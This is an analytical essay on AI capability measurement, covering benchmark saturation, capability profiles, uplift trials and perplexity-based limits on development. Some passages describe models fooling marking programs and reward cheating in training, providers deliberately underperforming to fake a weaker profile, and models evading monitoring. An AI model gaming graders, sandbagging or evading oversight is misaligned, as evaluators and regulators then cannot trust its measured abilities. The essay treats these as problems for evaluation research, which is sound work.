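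Sackett and colleagues conclude that the evidence favours samples over signs, because the methods at the top of their list are specific to the job. But their main estimates are 0.33 for work samples and 0.31 for tests of mental ability, a negligible difference. The case for samples also depends partly on counting structured interviews and job-knowledge tests as samples, although neither has people do the work. The gap is wider with an analysis of 113 studies from this century, which puts mental ability at 0.23, perhaps because jobs now involve more teamwork and less manufacturing. But that change could have lowered the figure for work samples too, and the 0.33 comes from older studies.

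The revision has a bigger effect on how much an ability test adds to other methods. Leaving mental ability out of a combination of six methods cut the validity from 0.66 to 0.46 on the old figures, but only from 0.61 to 0.56 on the new ones.

### How far the result carries over to AI

Hiring methods are designed to find differences between people who have most things in common. As Prunty and colleagues point out, employers assume that all applicants share basic abilities to perceive, reason and communicate. An employer who watches a mechanic align a motor does not also check that the mechanic can recognise the motor from another angle. AI systems have uneven profiles, so testers can't assume they have these basic abilities. As a result, a few work tasks are a weaker guide to the rest of the job, and a reasoning test is a weaker guide to reasoning elsewhere. The human data can't show which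 kind of test is weakened more. A large random sample of the work would still be reliable, and a profile that measured the basic abilities directly might be too.

The correlations found in people do not transfer to AI. Applicants for one job are fairly alike, whereas Zhu's leaderboard covered a wide range of models. That range helps explain why the plain average of other benchmarks predicted economic scores so well there, accounting for 77% of the variance (a correlation of about 0.88). The 0.31 for people therefore doesn't show that general scores predict poorly for AI.

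The two figures also predict different things. Supervisors' ratings reflect effort and helpfulness over months. Sackett and colleagues expect mental ability to matter more for what people can do at their best. A US Army study measured this by having observers with checklists watch soldiers carry out set tasks, such as repairing a radio. Experts who mark a model's report or spreadsheet are judging something closer to best performance, so capability measures might predict performance better for AI than for employees.

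In a 1982 review of work samples, Robertson and Kandola found a median correlation of 0.75 between tests of decision-making and performance in an assessment centre. They cautioned that such a correlation may show only that two tests are alike, and that someone still has to connect them to the job. The same caution applies to the correlation of 0.67 between EconEvals and GDPval, because benchmarks are still tests.

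Work-sample tests can include far more tasks for AI than for people. An applicant can attempt only a few realistic tasks, and a person's performance varies greatly from one task to another. *Educational Assessment* examines this problem in plans for a national examination system in the United States. If applicants' true success rates on a job's tasks averaged 60%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, scores on four pass-or-fail tasks would correlate with those rates at only about 0.38, because luck would account for most of the differences in score. With 400 tasks, the correlation would be 0.97. A model can attempt 400 tasks, so work samples can probably be more valid for AI than their modest validity for people suggests. Aptitude tests gain less from extra length because they already fit many short items into an hour. However, long tests also make detailed capability profiles possible,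 since a profile with 18 separate scales requires a test-taker that can answer thousands of items. Testing with work samples also requires someone to mark the 400 pieces of work.

The last difference concerns training. A work sample is little use for choosing among school-leavers who will learn the job after they are hired. Sackett and colleagues still consider mental ability the best available predictor where training is long and expensive, although nobody has rechecked the supporting figures for the same statistical error. A general-purpose model can attempt most office tasks on the day a firm buys it, which removes one of employers' main reasons for testing abilities. That reason still applies if the firm plans to train the model further on its own records, or if the work does not exist yet and so cannot be sampled. Prunty and colleagues recommend their profiles for choosing which uses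 of AI to try out, and compare them to an aptitude assessment that shortlists candidates who must still pass a probationary period.

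## Which measurements keep their meaning as AI changes

Personnel psychologists could pool 85 years of hiring studies because job applicants change slowly. AI systems change within months, and a measurement can lose its meaning as they do. Systems may become able to solve even the hardest items, the work that the test represents may change, or developers may train on the test. The test's units may also have been unequal from the start.

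### Benchmarks that no longer separate the best systems

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked for saturation in 60 text benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when the top models score too close together to tell apart, near the highest score anyone has reached. For each benchmark, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the standard error of that gap, which is its statistical uncertainty:

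R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

saturation index = e^(−R²)

The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the uncertainty, and close to 0 when the gap is large. It was at least 0.7, the threshold for high saturation, on 29 of the 60 benchmarks, and at least 0.9 on 14 of those 29.

The finding that nearly half of the 60 benchmarks are saturated depends heavily on how the researchers calculated the uncertainty. The usual formula divides by the number of items. They divided by its square root, so that a few enormous benchmarks would not dominate the results. Suppose the best model scores 90% and the fifth 85% on a benchmark of 400 items. The usual formula gives a standard error of 2.3 points and an index of 0.01. With their formula, the 400 items count as only 20, which gives a standard error of about 10 points and an index of 0.79. Fewer benchmarks would count as saturated under the usual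 formula, but their ranking by saturation would hardly change (a rank correlation of 0.92), so the ranking is more trustworthy than the count.

The index also doesn't account for how high the scores are, so five models stuck near 20% would count as saturating a benchmark. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation and acknowledge that it is hard to distinguish from saturation in practice.

Among benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were already saturated, compared with 55% of those over five years old, but the trend was not statistically significant. Benchmarks with more items were less saturated, partly because of the formula used to measure saturation. Keeping the test questions private made no visible difference, though only four of the benchmarks had private questions. Akhtar and colleagues suspect that developers bring scores closer together by repeatedly optimising against the same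 tests, but their data come from a single snapshot of leaderboards, which cannot establish the cause.

A saturated benchmark can still accurately measure how well systems do a task. If every system on the market handles 99% of a firm's invoices correctly, the firm can buy the cheapest. Saturation is mainly a problem for people who use the benchmark to rank the best systems or track progress.

### A scale with no top

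Zhou and colleagues say that ADeLe's demand scales do not saturate, because the levels have no upper limit. This is true of the scales, but measuring a system also requires test items, and the hardest items are scarce for some capabilities. The ADeLe Team reports 1,390 usable items at level 5 for knowledge of the applied sciences, but only 19 for attention.

Suppose a future model solves 95% of the items at every level from 1 to 5. Its results don't show where it would start to fail, and the fitted curve falls only because of the artificial point of zero success at level 20. A least-squares fit with the researchers' weights puts the model's capability at about 10. Moving the artificial point to level 30 would raise that to about 13, so the profile of such a model mostly reflects an assumption about where success reaches zero.

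The remedy is to write harder items, which ADeLe can add with less disruption than indices whose scales shift with the models included. Older systems would fail nearly all the new items, as their curves already predict, so their profiles would barely change. But somebody has to define the new levels, and the project page for ADeLe, which is still at version 1.0, invites other researchers to extend the rubrics. The rule of thumb that each level is ten times rarer among people than the last fails at level 11, which would mean one person in ten billion, more people than are alive. Levels that high need a definition that does not refer to people.

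A change of rater could also move the levels. When Prunty and colleagues had two language models rate the same items, GPT-4o gave higher ratings for cognitive flexibility and Gemini 3 Flash gave higher ratings for semantic memory. The researchers averaged the two sets of ratings, but a future evaluator may have neither model. If a new rater puts every item half a level higher on some scale, every system it profiles will seem to have gained half a level. The agreement index that Zhou and colleagues use is poor at detecting such a shift, since two raters that always differed by exactly one level would still score about 0.83. Evaluators could detect it by having each new rater rate a fixed set of old items.

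### Work as an anchor

Prunty and colleagues expect the demands of work to change far more slowly than AI, but offer no data to support this. They are probably right about single tasks. Checking a contract for missing clauses requires much the same abilities as it did ten years ago. But a job is a mix of tasks, and AI can change the mix. Suppose a clerk spends 60% of the week writing letters and 40% checking them. Once AI writes the drafts, the clerk may spend 10% writing and 90% checking. Neither task has changed, but a job profile based on the old mix would give far too much weight to writing.

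Employers can update a job profile quickly. Prunty and colleagues asked 410 employees to choose their five most important activities and, for each, to divide 100 points among the capabilities it requires. This took about half an hour per person, so an organisation could repeat it every year.

Work samples go out of date in the same way. A score of 85% on GDPval will still describe performance on tasks drawn from past work, but it will become a poorer measure of performance on the work accountants or nurses currently do. The standard of comparison may change too. If experts use AI to produce new reference answers, matching those answers half the time will be a greater achievement than it was in 2025.

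Comparing models only with one another, as Artificial Analysis now does on the GDPval tasks, requires no new expert work, but it doesn't measure how good the models are in absolute terms. If every model improved equally, the Elo ratings could stay the same even though many more of their work products might be good enough for a client.

METR's time horizons are based on how long tasks take people, which costs more to measure as the tasks get longer. At METR's rates of $50 to $100 an hour, having four people do a 40-hour task costs $8,000 to $16,000 before bonuses. A 160-hour task, which takes a working month, costs four times as much. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the cost of timing one task at the limit of what AI can do will rise about tenfold a year. At that rate, the horizon will also grow by about a fifth during the month people spend on a 160-hour task.

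Designing the tasks is also slow. METR and Epoch AI built a set of long programming tasks called MirrorCode, and models seem to have partly mastered it before it was finished. These difficulties help explain why METR now relies mostly on estimated times and treats the old test as unreliable above 16 hours. Estimates take little work, but as experts come to use AI every day, they will have to guess how long a job would take without it.

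### Training on the test

Developers can train a model on any task that a program can mark. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a program marks the attempts, and training makes successful attempts more likely. An automatically graded benchmark supplies both the tasks and the marking program. Tasks that need expert judgement are harder to use this way, but a developer can train a second model to imitate the experts' judgements and use it as the marker.

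Whether this spoils the measurement depends on what the model learns. If it memorises the answers or learns to fool the marking program, its score misstates even how well it does the task. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's analysis of SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software. OpenAI found that scores increasingly reflected whether models had seen the relevant code in training, and that many of the tasks models often failed had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions.

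Suppose instead that the model really learns the task, but little else. Such narrow training harms a capability estimate more than a task score. For example, heavy training on olympiad mathematics might raise the model's success rate on new olympiad problems from 50% to 90%. The 90% is a fair measure of its ability at olympiad mathematics. But ADeLe's battery includes 1,664 olympiad problems, so the model's level for logical reasoning will rise too. An evaluator who compares that level with the demands of a legal argument will predict better legal reasoning, which may not have improved at all.

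Leaked answers can distort a capability profile less than a single benchmark score, because a profile combines many benchmarks. If a model memorises a benchmark that supplies a tenth of the items at some level, its score on that benchmark might rise from 50% to 100%, while its success rate at that level rises only from 50% to 55%. This protection fails if developers train on the whole battery, which they could do with ADeLe because all its items are public.

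Publication also undermines one of ADeLe's safeguards, the ratings for atypicality. Once the battery is online, every item has appeared on the internet, so the original ratings no longer describe what newer models may have seen. Zhou and colleagues also warn that a dishonest provider could use the public rubrics to decide which items its model should fail, producing a believable profile of a weaker system.

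New items are the best defence against prior exposure in both kinds of evaluation. Demand ratings make them more useful, because an evaluator can match each new item with an old one that has the same ratings. If a model solves 80% of the old items and 60% of the new ones, exposure to the old items is a likely reason. Without ratings, the evaluator couldn't tell whether the new items were harder.

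### Order without distance

If Lewis is right that no measure of AI capability has equal units, current measures rank AI systems without showing how far apart they are. Saying that one system is twice as capable as another requires both equal units and a true zero, like the Kelvin scale's.

A benchmark score counts correct answers, and equal differences in that count may not be equal differences in ability. Someone who gets six sums out of ten right is probably better at mathematics than someone who gets four, but we wouldn't call them 50% better. A score that is loosely related to an ability can still be used to rank AI systems, but measuring how far apart they are requires a very tight relation, which evaluators have not shown.

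Elo ratings have an exact meaning as odds of winning. A lead of 200 points corresponds to odds of about 3 to 1, and 400 points to 10 to 1, whoever the players are. But these odds don't measure how much more skill one player has. The best chess programs never lose to people, so their odds of winning are infinite, but they are not infinitely better at chess.

The distances on the Epoch Capabilities Index depend on the S-shaped curve its designers chose. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, going from 27% to 50% counts as one unit and going from 50% to 88% as two. A different curve could fit the data about as well and give different distances. If each benchmark can have its own curve shape, the data determine only the order of the scores. Lewis admits that another common curve would hardly change the overall picture.

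Lewis is more worried that people design benchmarks to distinguish between the models available at the time. Benchmarks released since 2024 distinguish between models about 1.5 times as sharply as older benchmarks do, and they concentrate on mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where the newest models are strongest. The acceleration that Ho and colleagues found in 2024 may therefore come partly from the benchmarks, though Lewis calls his evidence for this far from conclusive.

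The same argument applies to time horizons. On METR's tasks, the horizon doubles with each gain of about six percentage points in the share solved. The same results therefore look like steady progress when plotted as scores and like exponential growth when plotted in hours. If each hour represented an equal step in capability, going from Claude Opus 4.5 (about five hours) to Opus 4.6 (about 12) would be a bigger advance than all previous progress in AI. Lewis suggests that the growth is exponential because the time people need grows exponentially as tasks get harder for them.

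This is a good objection to reading the chart as a graph of intelligence, but it doesn't affect forecasts of task length. Predicting success doesn't require equal steps between the levels of a scale either. If an evaluator replaced every level with its square and redrew the success curve to match, all the predicted probabilities would stay the same.

### Does ADeLe have a ratio scale?

Zhou and colleagues make the strongest claim about units. They say their scales have a true zero and meaningful ratios, so an item at level 6 demands twice as much as one at level 3. By "twice as much" they mean that doubling the level halves the log odds of success. The log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, and they are 0 when the chance of success is 50%.

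However, this does not follow from the fitted curve, where the log odds are s(θ − x), with θ the system's capability, x the item's level and s the slope. With a capability of 4.5 and a slope of 1, the log odds are 2.5 at level 2 and 0.5 at level 4, so doubling the level cuts them to a fifth. They halve only if the lower level is a third of the system's capability.

Other interpretations of the levels give very different ratios. Under the rule of thumb about people, a thousandth as many people can solve a level 6 item as a level 3 item. Prunty and colleagues, who use similar rubrics, treat each level as multiplying the difficulty by about 2.7, which makes a level 6 item about 20 times as difficult as a level 3 item.

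Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), several of whom had worked on ADeLe, tested the rule of thumb in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*. They rated items from school and reasoning tests that people had taken, and asked language models to estimate how many people worldwide would solve each one. Under the rule, success should become ten times rarer with each level on every scale. Instead, it became about 32 times rarer for volume, 17 times for attention and 5 times for knowledge, and hardly changed for comprehension and spatial reasoning. How much harder items get from level 3 to level 4 therefore depends on the scale.

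The exact figures are uncertain because the worldwide success rates are language models' estimates. The researchers checked the method by having the models predict a whole sample's results from those of a subgroup, such as the younger test-takers. On one set of reasoning tests, the predictions were very accurate, with correlations above 0.92. On an international school test, adjusting the subgroup's results made them less accurate. The models' predictions correlated with the whole sample's results at only about 0.5 to 0.7, compared with about 0.83 for the subgroup's unadjusted results.

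Romero and colleagues also defend defining levels by human success rates. They argue that scientists set many units by agreement, such as the metre, which began as a fraction of the distance from the pole to the equator. This is a good answer to the objection that a unit based on people must be arbitrary. A level could mean "ten times rarer among people" by definition, and the world's population changes much more slowly than the population of AI models. But the agreement would fix only what the number means. As Lewis says, it would still be unclear whether each step represents an equal gain in capability. Scientists came to trust temperature scales because different thermometers roughly agreed and physicists eventually explained why, but ADeLe's scales do not yet agree with one another.

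### What survives

| Measurement | Rank | Rate of change | Absolute level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate on fixed tasks | Until the best systems score alike | Only as percentage points on those tasks | Yes, for the work as it was when sampled |
| Elo rating | While judges can tell the products apart | Only relative to rivals | No |
| Epoch index | Yes, except between close scores | Depends on the assumed curve and the mix of benchmarks | No |
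| Time horizon | Up to the longest well-timed tasks | As doublings of task length | In hours, for similar tasks |
| ADeLe profile | On each scale, up to about level 5 | Not until researchers calibrate the levels | Up to about level 5, with the same rubrics and a consistent rater |

Task-oriented evaluation is better at preserving an absolute level of performance, because a success rate on a known set of tasks stays true even when the tasks are out of date. Capability-oriented evaluation is better for comparing systems from different periods, because it can place old and new systems on the same scale even if they took different tests. However, its rankings of systems are more reliable than its estimates of the distances between them.

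AI evaluators can check whether a scale has shifted by keeping the files of an open model and giving it a new test years later. The model itself hasn't changed, so if its measured level differs from the old one, the scale has shifted. Psychologists can't make this check with people, because they can't retest the job applicants of 1974 as they were then.

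## Which measurements serve decisions

People usually consult AI measurements to make a decision. A company wants to know which work to hand over to AI, a safety official wants to know whether a model would help someone make a virus, and AI developers may want to agree on when to slow down. A scale whose scores stay comparable for years may not help with any of these decisions, and good evidence for one can be nearly useless for another.

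### Choosing which work to give to AI

A company with hundreds of kinds of tasks can't run a pilot for each one, so it needs a way to choose where to start. Prunty and colleagues intended their capability profiles to guide this choice, and surveyed employees about what their work requires. Of the 539 respondents, the researchers kept the 410 who finished the questionnaire, passed a quiz on the capabilities and did not rush. They worked in six domains: warehouses and logistics; manufacturing and repair; data and programming; administration and planning; customer service, marketing and human resources; and hospitality and sales.

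Each employee picked five activities from a list of 18 that included checking, researching and building rapport, then divided 100 points among the five capabilities that mattered most for each activity. Problem solving and decision making ranked at or near the top of the activities in every domain. The capabilities that received the most points were also much the same almost everywhere: planning, language, factual memory, working memory and memory for procedures. Activities differed mainly in their secondary requirements, such as social understanding for work with other people.

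A system's suitability for an activity, S, is a weighted average of its capability levels:

ln S = Σ w_k c_k

Here w_k is the share of the points that employees gave to capability k, and c_k is the system's level on it. The six systems averaged about 4.0 for language, 2.0 for planning and 5.6 for factual memory. An activity that was 50% language, 30% planning and 20% factual memory would therefore score 3.7. If the language and planning shares were swapped, it would score 3.3.

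Gemini 3.1 Pro came first on all 18 activities and Gemini 3 Flash came second. A buyer choosing among these six systems would have made the same choice from the systems' average capability levels, without the employee survey. The survey is more useful for choosing activities. When Prunty and colleagues combined suitability with how important employees considered each activity, researching, administration and analysing data ranked as the best activities for AI. In one company with 35 respondents, the best were communicating and researching. Problem solving and computer use were also important there, but suited the systems less well.

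Prunty and colleagues say that these scores can shortlist uses of AI but can't replace a pilot, because the points measure how important a capability is, not how much of it the work demands. Someone who checks expense claims and someone who checks merger agreements might divide their 100 points the same way. A system would then get the same score for both jobs, although it might handle nearly all the expense claims and hardly any of the agreements. Rating real work with the demand rubrics would solve this, but most companies have no suitable collection of work to rate, and employees don't have time to rate everything they do.

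The scores are also relative. The single-company chart divides activities at the median, so about half of them will always count as well suited to AI, even if AI would fail at all of them. The company could choose a fixed threshold instead, but it would need pilot results to know where to put it.

Another weakness is that employees can give points only to capabilities they notice using. They seldom chose object permanence, the systems' weakest capability, probably because adults rely on it without thinking. A capability with no points drops out of the formula, so the scores may be too high for the activities in which AI would fail in ways people don't expect.

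A company therefore needs to pilot AI on a fair sample of its own work before it hands anything over, and the pilot should record both the number of mistakes and how serious they are. The profile could save effort earlier by narrowing the list of activities to pilot. With 50 tasks per activity, piloting a shortlist of four would mean grading 200 pieces of work instead of the 900 needed for all 18. The saving is worthwhile only if the shortlist contains the right activities, and nobody has yet checked this by comparing suitability scores with pilot results.

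A ministry planning schools or retraining can't run a trial of AI in every occupation, and its decisions may depend on how AI develops over the next decade. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published its AI Capability Indicators for such users in June 2025. The indicators are nine scales, including language, problem solving, social interaction and manipulation of objects, each with five levels described in ordinary words. Experts reviewed the available evidence and placed the AI of late 2024 at level 2 or 3 on every scale.

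Using expert judgement, the OECD can cover abilities that have no good benchmark, and a minister can understand the levels without learning statistics. But the scale has only five levels, so AI can improve a great deal without reaching the next one, and a panel that meets occasionally may report a change long after it happens. The levels also have no success rates, so they can inform a curriculum but not a hospital's decision about whether to buy a triage system.

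### Judging what AI adds to people

A model can do well on a biology test without making anyone better at biology. To judge the danger or the benefit of giving people AI, one has to know how much better they do with it than without it, which researchers call uplift:

uplift = success rate with AI − success rate without AI

The score of an AI working alone measures neither of these rates.

In mid-2025, benchmark results suggested that AI would give amateurs a large uplift in biology. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that the leading model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems in virus research.

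Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. A randomly chosen half could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the models' usual safety filters, while the other half could use only the internet. All participants worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

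The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Subject experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% with AI and 12% without. They overestimated both what novices could do with the internet alone and how much AI would add.

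Only nine people finished, so the ratio between the two success rates is very uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes the forecasters' ratio of 2.25, so the trial can't rule out that AI doubles a novice's chances. The trial is more informative about the difference in percentage points. A rough interval for that difference runs from −9 to +6, well short of the 15 points that forecasters expected. A company training laboratory staff would care mainly about the difference in points. A safety official would also care about the ratio, because if many people tried to make a dangerous virus, doubling even a small success rate could matter a great deal.

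The AI group did better on other measures. In that group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. More people in the AI group also reached the intermediate step in 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling the results after the trial, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

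The researchers suggest some reasons why the benchmarks were misleading. Experts wrote the benchmark questions in technical language, but novices may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. The models often gave participants incorrect sequences and materials for assembling DNA. Much laboratory skill is also easier to show than to describe, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Participants who used AI more were not more successful at growing cells.

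Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect when novices only had to solve biology problems on a computer. With AI, they were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone. The groups were small (ten people did the written tasks and 47 the coding tasks), and the 4.16 can't be compared directly with the 1.4 because one measures accuracy on questions and the other measures completion of laboratory tasks. The AI models often did better alone than the novices did with their help, so some of the models' ability was evidently lost when people used them. More may be lost when people have to carry out the advice by hand.

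A better benchmark or a more detailed capability profile would not fill this gap, because both describe the AI and leave out the person. A trial like Hong and colleagues' is a work sample that tests the person and the AI together, but it is slow. The last session was in August 2025, and by the time the results came out in February 2026, developers had already released stronger models. The researchers warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

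Benchmarks are faster than trials, and a low score can be more useful than a high one. If a model performing at its best can't answer written questions about a procedure, it probably can't guide a novice through it either. A high score shows only that the model has knowledge that might help, which is a good reason to run a trial or to add safeguards while waiting for one.

Programming offers a similar case, this time about AI's benefits. By early 2025, AI models scored well on programming benchmarks, and most earlier studies, often with artificial tasks, had found that AI made programmers faster. METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) studied 246 real tasks from software projects that its 16 participants knew well. The trial randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. The developers expected AI to cut their working time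 by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had done so by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%).

The benchmarks may have accurately measured what they tested. A model that repairs unfamiliar code can save a newcomer hours but be little help to someone who has worked on the project for years and has to explain the context to the model and check its work. The developers' own impressions were no better a guide, so companies that judge AI by asking their staff whether it helps may be misled.

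METR started a second trial in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. Developers who had been in the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why METR's researchers don't trust these figures. More developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and AI probably helps these developers most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who was willing to join. Some developers ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure how much time they spent on each task. Becker and colleagues think AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026, but they consider their data very weak evidence of how much.

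One way around the refusals is to give everybody AI. In METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants got either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and had eight hours of their own working time to make a program for training AI models run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. This design suits a company deciding whether to pay for a newer model. It doesn't show how much either model helps compared with no AI, and a single task can't show whether the same speedup applies to other work.

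Even if AI tools make each programmer more productive, the firm may not benefit. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) examines 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools raised coding productivity by more than they raised the firms' software output. With AI agents, code review was the bottleneck, because colleagues took longer to check each change and sent more changes back for revision. A trial that times only the programmer's work would record the faster coding but miss the extra review and revision.

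The most useful evidence for judging an AI's danger or benefit is a randomised comparison in which the people who would use the AI do the relevant work with or without it. The comparison should measure the outcome the decision-maker cares about, such as completed procedures or released software. Task-oriented benchmarks are closer to this than capability profiles because they use the relevant kind of problem, but neither can measure how often people succeed without AI.

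### Setting limits on development

Limits on AI development raise a different problem, because they should apply before a dangerous system is in use and must cover uses that nobody has thought of. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed that AI companies use a measure called perplexity for such limits.

The first stage of training a language model, called pretraining, teaches it to predict text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. To test the result, researchers show the model new text and record the probability p_i that it gave to each token that actually came next. Over N tokens,

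loss = −(1/N) Σ ln p_i

perplexity = e^loss

If the model gives one token a probability of 1/2 and the next a probability of 1/8, the loss is (0.69 + 2.08)/2 = 1.39 and the perplexity is 4. Lower values are better for both. A perplexity of 4 means the model's predictions are as uncertain, on average, as a choice among four equally likely options.

Pachocki argues that most of the intelligence of modern AI comes from learning to predict text, and that other training methods mainly harness it. He would like AI companies to agree on limits based on loss and other measures. Each company would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. To start the process, he published OpenAI's own results, measured on its internal source code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026).

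Testers can measure perplexity without a list of capabilities, rubrics or expert graders, and they can easily find text that a model has not seen because people write more every day. A METR researcher quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers perplexity a much better basis for limits than computing power, because developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same computers. However, perplexity is a score on a single task, predicting text, that people use as evidence of general capability, so it needs the same evidence of transfer as any other test.

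*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that the model with lower perplexity is not always more accurate, because perplexity also depends on confidence. For example, a model that chooses correctly between two options 90% of the time, and is always 99.9% sure of its choice, has a perplexity of about 2.0. A model that is correct only 80% of the time, and always 80% sure, has a lower perplexity of about 1.65.

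The main objection concerns what happens after pretraining. In a second stage, reinforcement learning, developers train the model to solve problems, write code and act as an assistant. Perplexity is a measure of the pretrained model, so it doesn't register these gains. In Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan published his company's own loss figures in reply to Pachocki, and agreed that loss is good for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's capability index, and the two disagreed. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports the index scores, and 极客慢生活's *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (2026) gives the losses:

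| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which had a higher score. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on OpenAI's chart, although they came out almost three years apart. If companies had agreed in 2023 not to go much below GPT-4's loss, the limit would have affected GPT-4.5 but otherwise done little to hold OpenAI back until GPT-5.3.

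In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. He predicted the scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models on the Epoch Capabilities Index from their perplexity and release date. Among models with the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight models overall. The first rate is 52% of the second (with an interval from 35% to 75%), so if the same holds for the leading companies, the limit would slow progress by about half at most. The slowdown could be smaller, because companies that couldn't improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else. Ivanov adds that halving the pace might still be worthwhile.

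Kaplan expects the same shift of effort and considers it dangerous. A badly designed reinforcement learning exercise can reward cheating. Anthropic has found evidence that faulty exercises contributed to some recent incidents with its models, so a limit that pushed companies towards reinforcement learning could make their models less safe. Kaplan also objects that developers could make a model's loss look worse while barely reducing its abilities. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but could otherwise have any level of ability.

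Any measure becomes easier to abuse once it serves as a limit. Developers normally want their scores to look good, and evaluators have learned to check for leaked answers and training on the test. A limit gives developers a reason to make their systems look less capable instead. Zhou and colleagues warned that capability profiles are open to this abuse, and capability indices are too. Outside testers with access to the model would have to look for hidden ability, as they now look for memorised answers.

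Loss is also hard to compare between companies, because they divide text into tokens differently and test on different material. If each company uses its own source code, a loss of 0.88 at one is barely comparable with a loss of 0.88 at another. An outside body could reduce this problem by keeping a private collection of new text and measuring the loss per character. Even then, it would be unclear which level of loss is dangerous. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who observed that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on the chart. A government therefore couldn't tell from the loss what it would be preventing.

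Kaplan proposes tracking loss along with how capable models are after training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. Anthropic already measures overall capability with the index in the table above. It uses the same method as the Epoch index but adds Anthropic's own benchmarks, according to *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*. The online reference entry *Epoch AI* reports that Anthropic's index covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and that its scores are not comparable with Epoch's.

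Anthropic has included the index in its risk evaluations since Claude Mythos Preview, to see whether growth in capabilities is speeding up. The test compares two slopes, so if the best score rises by 15 points a year and then by 30, the rate of progress on the index has doubled. This ratio doesn't depend on the index's arbitrary zero and unit, but it assumes that the scale has equal steps, and Lewis thinks no current measure does. Adding benchmarks on which the newest models happen to do well could also make the index accelerate, and outsiders can't check for this when most of the benchmarks are secret.

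Agreement between measures helps only if they don't share flaws. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that METR's time horizons began growing 40% faster in October 2024, a few months after the Epoch index accelerated. Both changes roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. The accelerations may be real, but Lewis's doubts about the choice of tests apply to both measures.

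Even when an acceleration is real, an index score can't show its cause. Progress might speed up because companies spend more, because someone discovers a better training method, or because AI has started to do much of the research. The last of these worries people most, since it could lead to AI improving itself with little human control. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes more direct measures, including the share of the company's research that AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

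Such figures come from inside the companies, so their value depends on who can check them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research at the company. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it.

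A general measure such as loss or a capability index seems most useful as a tripwire. It can reflect progress in areas for which nobody has written a test, and passing an agreed value could oblige a company to stop and run specific tests, such as whether the finished model can evade monitoring. These task-oriented tests give a government definite results to act on, but they can miss dangers their designers did not foresee. If a company relied on loss alone, reinforcement learning could also take its model past the safety limit without triggering the tripwire, so the tripwire should include a measure of the finished model.
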